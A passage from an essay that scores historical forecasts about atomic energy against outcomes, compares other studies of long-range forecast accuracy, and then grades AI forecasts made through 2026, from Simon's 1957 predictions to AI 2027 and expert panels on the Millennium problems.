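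| Soddy, 1915 | Atomic energy will probably lead to annihilation | Weapons | Right | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Parsons, 1919 | Radium could release its energy suddenly | Weapons | Right | Right | – | – | Wrong |
| Aston, 1922 | Energy from hydrogen will remove all material limits | Power | Right | Right | Wrong | – | Mixed |
| Haldane, 1924 | Atomic energy, once usable, will annihilate humanity | Weapons | Right | – | Wrong | – | Wrong |
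| Millikan, 1928 | Heavy atoms will never supply much energy | Power | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – | Wrong |
| Churchill, 1931 | Vastly more important sources of power will come | Power | Right | Right | Wrong | – | Mixed |
| Rutherford, 1933 (conditional) | No useful energy with present means and knowledge | Power | Right | – | – | – | Right |
| Szilard, 1934 (conditional) | Neutrons will sustain a chain reaction in a suitable element | Power | Right | – | – | – | Right |
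| Bohr, 1936 | Practical atomic energy is becoming more remote | Power | Wrong | – | – | – | Wrong |
| Bohr, 1939 | A bomb would take a whole country's efforts | Weapons | Wrong | Wrong | – | – | Right |
| US Navy, 1939 | Uranium will power submarines | Abundance | Right | – | – | – | Right |
| Laurence, 1939 | A little uranium-235 would blow a 100-mile hole | Weapons | Right | Wrong | – | – | Right |
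| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | About 600 grams of uranium-235 is enough for a bomb | Weapons | Right | Wrong | – | – | Right |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | Material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | Weapons | Right | Near | – | Wrong | Right |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1941 | Bombs in three or four years | Weapons | Right | Right | – | Right | Right |
| Franck and colleagues, 1945 | An arms race, and much larger bombs within ten years | Weapons | Right | Right | – | Right | Right |
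| Groves, 1945 | A Soviet bomb in about 20 years | Weapons | Right | – | – | Wrong | – |
| Oppenheimer, 1947 | A substantial share of the world's power in 30 to 50 years | Power | Right | – | – | Right | Wrong |
| Szilard, 1947 | 15 million kilowatts from plutonium by the 1950s | Power | Right | Right | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Probably a hydrogen bomb within five years | Weapons | Right | Right | – | Right | Wrong |
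| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | Weapons | Wrong | – | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Strauss, 1954 | Electricity too cheap to meter | Abundance | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bhabha, 1955 | Fusion power within 20 years | Power | Wrong | – | – | Wrong | Not yet |
| Von Neumann, 1955 | Free energy in a few decades | Abundance | Wrong | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
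| Britain, 1957 | 5,000 to 6,000 megawatts by 1965 | Power | Right | Right | – | Wrong | Right |
| Tybout, 1957 | Reactors will supply a modest share of American energy | Abundance | Right | – | Right | – | Right |
| Ford, 1958 | A car with its own reactor | Abundance | Wrong | – | – | – | Wrong |

The next table shows how many of the scored forecasts were right. "Scientists" means people who studied the atom or worked on atomic projects. "Officials" includes official committees, though scientists sat on three of them. The outsiders are Wells, Parsons, Haldane, Churchill, Laurence, Russell, Tybout and Ford.

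| Group | Direction | Technical magnitude | Social magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 11 of 13 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 12 |
| Power | 9 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 11 |
| Abundance | 2 of 5 | – | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
| 1900 to 1938 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 12 |
| 1939 to 1944 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | – | 1 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
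| 1945 to 1960 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Scientists | 10 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 14 |
| Officials | 6 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Outsiders | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 |
| All 30 | 22 of 30 | 9 of 16 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 13 | 12 of 28 |

These groups are so small that one more correct date would double the timing score for power. Even if the 13 timing scores were a random sample, 5 right out of 13 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 68 percent.

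The total for direction is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the early forecasts are about one event, the release of atomic energy. When it happened, everyone who had predicted it was proved right at once, so their successes are closer to one success than to ten.

### Physical effects and social effects

Forecasters judged the size of physical effects much better than the size of social ones. In the table, they were right about the size of 9 of 16 physical effects and 1 of 10 social effects. Among all the scored forecasts, they were right about 16 of 28 physical effects and 1 of 16 social effects, counting the number of countries with the bomb as a social effect.

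The gap also appears within single forecasts. Six forecasts in the table make both a technical and a social prediction, and none did better on the social one. Four of them (Soddy in 1909, Wells, Aston and Churchill) came closer on the technical prediction, and the other two (Soddy in 1915 and Millikan) were wrong on both. A physicist could calculate the energy in a gram of radium from its measured heat, but no measurement could show what people would do with that energy. Technical forecasts also failed where measurements were missing. Four of the seven clear technical errors date from 1939 and 1940, before anyone had enough uranium-235 to test.

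Most people who forecast the social effects of atomic energy forecast extreme ones, such as annihilation or unlimited wealth. Tybout was an exception. He expected reactors to supply a modest share of American energy, and he was right. The record is good evidence against bold social forecasts, but it contains too few modest ones to show whether they fail as often.

### Too early for power, too late for the Soviet bomb

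A common summary of this history is that people expected atomic power too soon and atomic weapons too late. The summary is right about power, since all seven forecasts of power stations and fusion plants that clearly got the timing wrong were too early: Wheeler's, the Manhattan District's, Bhabha's, Euratom's, Britain's in 1957 and two of Szilard's.

The evidence that forecasters expected weapons too late is weaker than it looks. Eleven of the 12 wrong dates for the first Soviet bomb were too late, but they all concern the same bomb, and Groves and American intelligence made three each. In Britain and America, the MAUD Committee, the National Academy of Sciences and Bush (twice) expected their own side's bomb somewhat earlier than it came, although only the MAUD Committee's estimate was far enough off to count as wrong. Russell and Snow also expected disaster too soon.

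A different rule fits better, which is that people underestimated how long their own projects would take and overestimated how long a rival would need. That would explain why governments were too optimistic about the power stations they were building and too relaxed about the Soviet Union. But we came up with this rule after seeing the results, and the evidence about rivals comes from a single country, so the rule needs testing on other technologies.

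### The wrong process

Before 1939, forecasters mostly named the wrong mechanism. Of 29 forecasts scored on this point, 9 were right, 16 were wrong and 4 were mixed. Three of the nine correctly denied that a particular process would work. Two more were about luminous dials and the stars. The other four, by Szilard, Landau, Joliot-Curie and Rutherford, date from 1934 to 1936, after Chadwick had identified the neutron.

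Badash and colleagues conclude that the optimists expected progress to come from making known processes more efficient, and that no one anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. This is slightly unfair to Szilard and Landau, who worked out what a new reaction would have to do, even though they did not foresee fission.

Forecasts improved only briefly after the discovery of fission. Forecasters named the right process in all six of the table's forecasts from 1939 to 1944, but in only three of the ten from 1945 onward. By then the physics was largely settled, and forecasters had to identify what would limit an industry or prevent a war.

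Correct timing did not mean that the forecaster understood the process. Of the five forecasts in the table with correct timing, the three by Wells, Oppenheimer and the General Advisory Committee have the wrong mechanism.

### Specialists and outsiders

Specialists did not clearly do better than outsiders. Scientists and officials together got the direction right in 16 of 22 cases and outsiders in 6 of 8, which is almost the same rate. Specialists did better on mechanism, with 10 of 20 right against 2 of 8, but the rates would be equal if two more of the outsiders' forecasts had been scored as right.

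The outsiders were right about technical magnitude in 3 of 4 cases, but much of that success came from specialists. Wells took his figures from Soddy, and Churchill worked from a draft by Lindemann.

The result also depends on who counts as a specialist. Badash and colleagues describe Szilard as "not yet a nuclear physicist" when he took his first idea for a chain reaction to Rutherford. If his 1934 forecast is counted as an outsider's, outsiders score 3 of 9 on mechanism and specialists score 9 of 19.

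This would not have surprised Rutherford. In a 1936 lecture, he doubted that even the most imaginative scientist could foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, "except in rare cases". He suggested that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to watch for discoveries that might harm the public.

### What the deniers said

Between 1914 and 1938, 12 of the scored forecasts denied that people could make practical use of atomic energy, or of some form of it. Five had a condition or a time limit:

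- Rutherford in 1914 ("at present")
- Fermi in 1923 ("at least in the near future")
- Rutherford in 1933 (present means and knowledge)
- Rabi, La Mer and Lind in 1933, who agreed with him
- Szilard in 1936 (unless someone found a heavy neutron)

The other seven were flat denials, at least in the form that survives. So denials were conditional more often than popular accounts suggest, but most were flat. Four of the five conditional denials were right. None of the flat ones was entirely right, though Millikan's denial that people would use fusion still holds for power stations.

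Popular lists of failed predictions rarely keep the conditions attached to the forecasts, and they can get other details wrong. Time once printed a list in which Einstein flatly rules out nuclear energy in 1932, but the headline that Badash and colleagues cite dates from December 1934. In the same list, Lord Kelvin dismisses X-rays in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them.

### Changing the rules

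The timing score changes most when the scoring rule changes. If a timing forecast counts as right when the event took between half and twice as long as predicted, the MAUD Committee's forecast and Britain's 1957 plan become right. Russell's forecast becomes undecided, because twice his 50 years ends in 2050. The timing score rises from 5 of 13 to 7 of 12.

The same five forecasts pass under a stricter limit. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, or if the event fell within a range the forecaster gave.

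Leaving out fiction removes only Wells. The timing score falls to 4 of 12, technical magnitude falls to 8 of 15, and social magnitude becomes 1 of 9. More importantly, the only remaining forecast from before 1939 with a timing score is Birkenhead's, which is open until 2030. Almost nobody tried to predict when atomic energy would arrive before fission was discovered, so the record can't show how well people could have done it.

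Counting "near" as right raises the score for technical magnitude from 9 to 11 out of 16. The gap between the scores for physical and social effects remains under all of these changes.

### How other forecasts have done

Several researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts about other subjects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. As with the atomic forecasts, predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

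Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. If that holds generally, forecasters don't deserve extra trust just for being enthusiastic or sceptical.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) examines 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About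 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard.

Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50 percent in any other field. He asked whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. Atomic energy had no comparable trend before 1939.

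One of the four worst-rated forecasts was that nuclear explosives would be used for mining, excavation and power. Kahn and Wiener also suspected that fast breeder reactors would be "widely built in the 1980s and 1990s", which did not happen.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the 100 estimates, though this can be read loosely, and they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser points out, however, that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Five-to-one odds mean a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that. Very few atomic forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their confidence in the same way.

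Mullins and her team collected 769 forecasts, about technology and other subjects, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All the forecasts were made at least ten years ahead. The team could check 435 of them, and 152 of those (35 percent) succeeded.

| Group | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56 of 135 | 41 percent |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37 percent |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31 percent |
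| Economy | 17 of 91 | 19 percent |
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48 percent |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16 percent |

The low score for economic forecasts fits the atomic record, in which people misjudged prices and wealth. But the high score for demographic forecasts shows that some facts about society are fairly predictable. Populations change slowly, and most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born.

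The low score for experts is weaker evidence than it appears because all 61 forecasts came from one 1964 study by the research organization RAND, so the fault may lie with that study and not with experts in general. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as forecasts for 10 years ahead, but the 30 percent rule allows a larger error in years for a longer forecast. Mullins found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, which suggests that the overly early dates forecast for atomic power reflect something about that subject or the people who forecast it.

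Mullins concluded that every method did better than uninformed guessing. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned her study, did not find this comparison convincing in its review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. It is hard to say what a random guess would be when the question is open-ended, and whether a success rate of 35 percent is good depends on how hard the events were to predict.

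For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he was trying to avoid forecasters who were famous for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out their stories. The figures below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead and omit ambiguous cases.

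| Writer | All predictions | Technology only |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44 percent) | 11 of 15 (73 percent) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47 percent) | 85 of 167 (51 percent) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32 percent) | 14 of 34 (41 percent) |

All three writers' predictions about what technology could do were more accurate than their predictions as a whole, which also covered its effects on the economy and culture. One of Clarke's failed predictions was similar to the atomic forecasts. In 1960 he imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000.

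The percentages depend on how ambiguous predictions are counted and on who scores them. If ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov's success rate drops from 44 to 35 percent. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score predictions from one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb for 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified, and Spicer found it generally harsher than Arb.

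Karnofsky called the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and Leech (2022) largely agreed in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, written for Arb. That seems fair for Asimov and Clarke but generous to Heinlein, who got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

### Which forecasts survive

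Other collections give far more extreme results. Only about 20 percent of the technology forecasts Steven Schnaars examined in his book *Megamistakes* proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a study by Paul Crabtree in which about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. Much of the difference may come from which forecasts Schnaars and Crabtree examined and how generously they scored them.

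This effect can be large even when writers quote forecasts accurately. Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts and 300 come true. A historian looking for foresight finds one in ten of the successes and one in fifty of the failures, or 30 successes and 14 failures, which is a success rate of 68 percent. A journalist collecting blunders finds one in ten of the failures and one in fifty of the successes, or 70 failures and 6 successes, which is a success rate of 8 percent.

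This problem affects both the successes and the failures in the atomic record. People remember Wells and Szilard because they were right and Strauss because he was wrong. *Electrical futures past*, an essay on the history of electrical forecasts, mentions nuclear energy too cheap to meter alongside the paperless office and mass supersonic flight as predictions that never came true. Badash and colleagues name three novels besides Wells's that imagined atomic destruction, Anatole France's *Penguin Island* (1908), Harold Nicolson's *Public Faces* (1932) and J. B. Priestley's *The Doomsday Men* (1938), none of which is in the table.

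Many of the forecasts from before 1940 come from their survey, which was not a random sample. They wanted to document the discussion of atomic energy, so they looked for people who had taken part in it. They point out that most scientists were trying to understand the atom, not to harness its energy. Physicists who expected little to come of atomic energy, and didn't say so, left no forecasts to score.

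Forecasts that are neither good enough nor bad enough to quote get forgotten, even when someone writes them down. One of Open Philanthropy's examples, from 1967, predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The figures make sense only for nuclear power. The six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had about 90,000 megawatts of it in 2000, so the forecast was about four times too high. A fair sample would contain many ordinary, checkable errors like this one.

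Selection probably distorts the totals for direction most, because forecasts become famous by being spectacularly right or wrong about whether something would happen. It should matter less when we compare two scores for the same forecast, such as those for technical and social magnitude. It may still have some effect there, since people remember extravagant promises better than sober ones.

Some good forecasts may have stayed private. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook for January 1939 that he had seen a self-sustaining neutron reaction as a main hope for releasing atomic energy "since 1932-35". If so, he thought of the right mechanism at about the same time as Szilard and Landau. But he wrote this after seeing the evidence for fission, when it was easy to remember having expected something like it.

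## How forecasts about AI have fared up to 2026

The atomic record depends heavily on which forecasts people chose to remember. This is less of a problem for AI forecasts, because over the past decade researchers have asked hundreds of people the same questions, with dates attached, and published the dull answers along with the striking ones. Many of the answers are probabilities, and a forecaster who gave less than an even chance to something that happened is graded "leaned wrong", as Fermi was for his ten percent.

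### Early promises

Herbert Simon, who wrote about the economics of atomic power in 1950, had become one of the founders of AI by 1957. In a talk he wrote that year with the computer scientist Allen Newell, he forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which gives a timing ratio of about 4. The theorem is harder to date. A program at Argonne National Laboratory settled a long-open algebra problem in 1996, which gives a ratio of 3.9, but people had supplied the conjecture. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes a May 2026 result as the first time a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text) resolved a somewhat famous problem. That date gives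 a ratio of 6.9.

Simon and Newell also wrongly expected programs to succeed by imitating human rules of thumb. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching about 200 million chess positions a second, and language models learn from examples.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". They still can't in 2026, so the ratio of elapsed to predicted time is already above 3. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

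### The tournament of 2022

Recent forecasters made the opposite mistake about what AI could do. In 2022 researchers asked 169 people a total of 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in a relevant field, and the rest were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that now have answers.

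Four of these questions were about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
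|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| MMLU score | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| QuALITY score | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

The four results were closely related, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Treating them as unrelated would make it look too unlikely that all four would happen, with a chance of about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. Each group made one large mistake rather than four separate ones, just as the early atomic forecasters who got the direction right shared one success.

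The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. So a general reluctance to expect change does not explain the forecasters' mistake about AI. One possible explanation is that carbon capture needs expensive plants and paying customers, while a company can test a new model as soon as it has trained it.

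Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by various dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The panel's 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave similar answers.

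About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, working with the company's Claude model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

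The experts had expected the chance to stay below 50 percent until after 2030, so their timing ratio is at most about 0.2. Forecasters who answered later did little better. According to Williams, superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

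LEAP also published the panel's reasons. Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate reflected how quickly people worked without capable AI, so it was a poor guide once the method changed. Others who gave low probabilities argued that language models could only apply known techniques, and that a Millennium problem would need a new kind of AI. Those who gave high probabilities had a better account of the mechanism, as most expected steady improvements to existing models, combined with tools such as Lean, to be enough.

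Some low answers are partly excusable because the Clay Institute requires at least two years between publication and a prize. Some forecasters thought this rule made a 2027 prize almost impossible however good AI became.

Two confident statements from 2025, which some panel members cited in their answers to LEAP, are easier to score. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a group of mathematicians would need only "a year or year and a half" to solve a Millennium problem, which turned out to be Navier-Stokes. A rival company solved it after about 20 months, for a ratio of 1.3. In June the Clay Institute's president said "we're very far away" from AI contributing anything serious on any of the problems, and the Navier-Stokes solution proved him wrong within 15 months.

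There were many other successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions and that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months, either by AI alone or by people who relied heavily on it.

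A broader measure also shows faster progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026, forecasters who use the index estimated that it stood at 161 and was growing by 15 points a year. In November, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At the August rate, that 13-point rise would have taken more than ten months.

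### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest surveys, people who publish AI research forecast when machines will be able to do various jobs. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues received answers from 352 researchers, whose typical forecast was that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots could do this by 2023, so the forecast has a ratio of 0.7 and just passes. The researchers also expected AI to drive trucks by 2027 and write a bestselling novel by 2049.

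In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years sooner than in a survey a year earlier. But the researchers gave an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view, or that they expected employers to be very slow to use what machines could do.

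### AI 2027

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might advance to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. It describes this advance month by month, in enough detail that it is unusually easy to check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own forecast and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. That is a timing ratio of 1.54, just outside the limit. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, which is within the limit. Part of the improvement may come from the group dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been badly wrong.

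*AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the forecast gain. The revenue forecast was much closer. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion.

The group's forecasts about politics and security did worse than its forecasts about technology. In its scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. Leading companies in the scenario also protected themselves against criminal hackers and disloyal staff better than real ones do. The group says its largest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, although it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

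They were right to expect Chinese models to trail by a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more confident of an American lead in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. He expected freely available models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this forecast wrong, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Groves had similarly overestimated the American lead over the Soviet Union in building the atomic bomb.

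### Driverless cars and company leaders' deadlines

People who build AI have often promised results sooner than they could deliver them. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience driverless cars. Google's car project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. If he meant five years, it took 1.6 times as long as he forecast, a narrow miss.

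Elon Musk was much further off. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, because a software update would turn customers' cars into taxis. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, whereas a million robotaxis would give seven million a week even if each gave only one ride a day.

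AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects some of the most prominent claims. Of five that had come due by September 2026, it marks one as a hit, the Olympiad gold medal, and four as misses:

- **Geoffrey Hinton, 2016:** AI would make radiologists obsolete. He said this would happen within five years, but added that it might take ten, a qualification that people usually leave out. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.
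- **Elon Musk:** AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Sam Altman, January 2025:** the head of OpenAI wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers did adopt agents, but the change in output is hard to find.
- **Dario Amodei, March 2025:** the head of Anthropic said AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. It now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but software companies in general were nowhere near 90 percent by his deadline.

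A success rate of one in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the site deliberately picks the loudest forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes forecasts for the coming year and publishes a grade for every one, including its failures. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 were correct, 13 were partly correct and 23 were wrong.

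### What the new abilities have changed so far

Altman's forecast was about output, which depends on more than ability. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Both figures could be true. Suppose, for example, that writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed to release a program, and that deciding what to build, testing and approval take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes about 77 percent as long, so a team can release about 30 percent more programs in the same time. Similarly, free fuel would have cut electricity bills by only a fifth, because most of the cost of electricity lay elsewhere.

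Estimates of how much AI helps individual programmers also vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites an experiment by METR, an organization that tests AI models, which suggested that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this range is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about 4 times in an April 2026 survey. That is probably too high, because people tend to overrate tools they like and these respondents work for the company that sells the tool.

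AI's effects on employment are still small in national figures. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, a trade publication, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month. *Fortune* reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of around 1.7 million layoffs a month nationwide. The count excludes people whom companies would have hired if not for AI, and includes some whom companies would have laid off anyway.

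These figures bear on another forecast by Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Nothing like this has happened yet, but the forecast period doesn't end until 2030.

The mathematical results have had even less practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. He reasonably expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, but nobody can say how soon.

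Forecasters do not always overestimate AI's economic results. In a 2025 survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they expected only about half the revenue that leading AI companies went on to earn. Revenue measures what customers will pay, which can rise before they find out how much they gain. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated benchmark results and slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the economic error was small enough to be due to chance.

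The scores below use the same rules as the atomic forecasts. For timing, "early" means that the forecast date came before the event.

| Forecast | Direction | Technical magnitude | Social magnitude | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 (chess and a theorem) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong, early | Wrong |
| Simon, 1965 (any human work) | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Not stated | Wrong, early | Not stated |
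| Brin, 2012 (driverless cars) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong, early | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2016 (school essays) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Right | Not stated |
| Hinton, 2016 (radiologists) | Wrong so far | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong, early | Not stated |
| Musk, 2019 (a million robotaxis) | Wrong so far | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong, early | Not yet |
| Tournament, 2022 (Olympiad gold by 2025) | Leaned wrong | Leaned too low on benchmarks | Not stated | Leaned wrong, late | Not stated |
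| Hassabis, January 2025 (Navier-Stokes) | Right for the problem, wrong for the company | Not stated | Not stated | Right | Not stated |
| Altman, January 2025 (agents at work) | Right for use, wrong for output | Not stated | Wrong | Wrong, early | Not stated |
| Amodei, March 2025 (90 percent of code) | Right for leading AI companies | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong, early | Right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 (to mid-2026) | Mostly right | Near on SWE-bench | Right on revenue, wrong on public concern | Right, slightly early | Open |
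| LEAP experts, 2025 (Millennium problem) | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Wrong, late | Not stated |

The atomic record suggested that people underestimate how long their own projects will take. The AI record gives some independent support for this. When people forecast their own company's or field's work and clearly got the timing wrong, they always predicted results too early. The two panels, whose members were mostly forecasting other people's work, predicted them too late. Company leaders also have a financial reason to promise early results, so optimism may not fully explain the early forecasts.

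### Forecasts that are not yet due

The largest claims about AI are still unsettled. Nobody has built superintelligence, and AI has not caused human extinction or made goods and services generally abundant. Most forecasters who expect these things put them in 2027 or later, or give no date. *AI 2027* places a rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027, but the AI Futures Project now expects it later.

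The first milestone that the AI Futures Project forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically possible, so if governments or companies slow it down, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

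Expert panels expect slower change than the heads of AI companies do. Most forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) predict far less than the imminent superintelligence those leaders warn about. By spring 2026, the panel's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be as important as electricity by 2040, and another 35 percent chance that it would be more important, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

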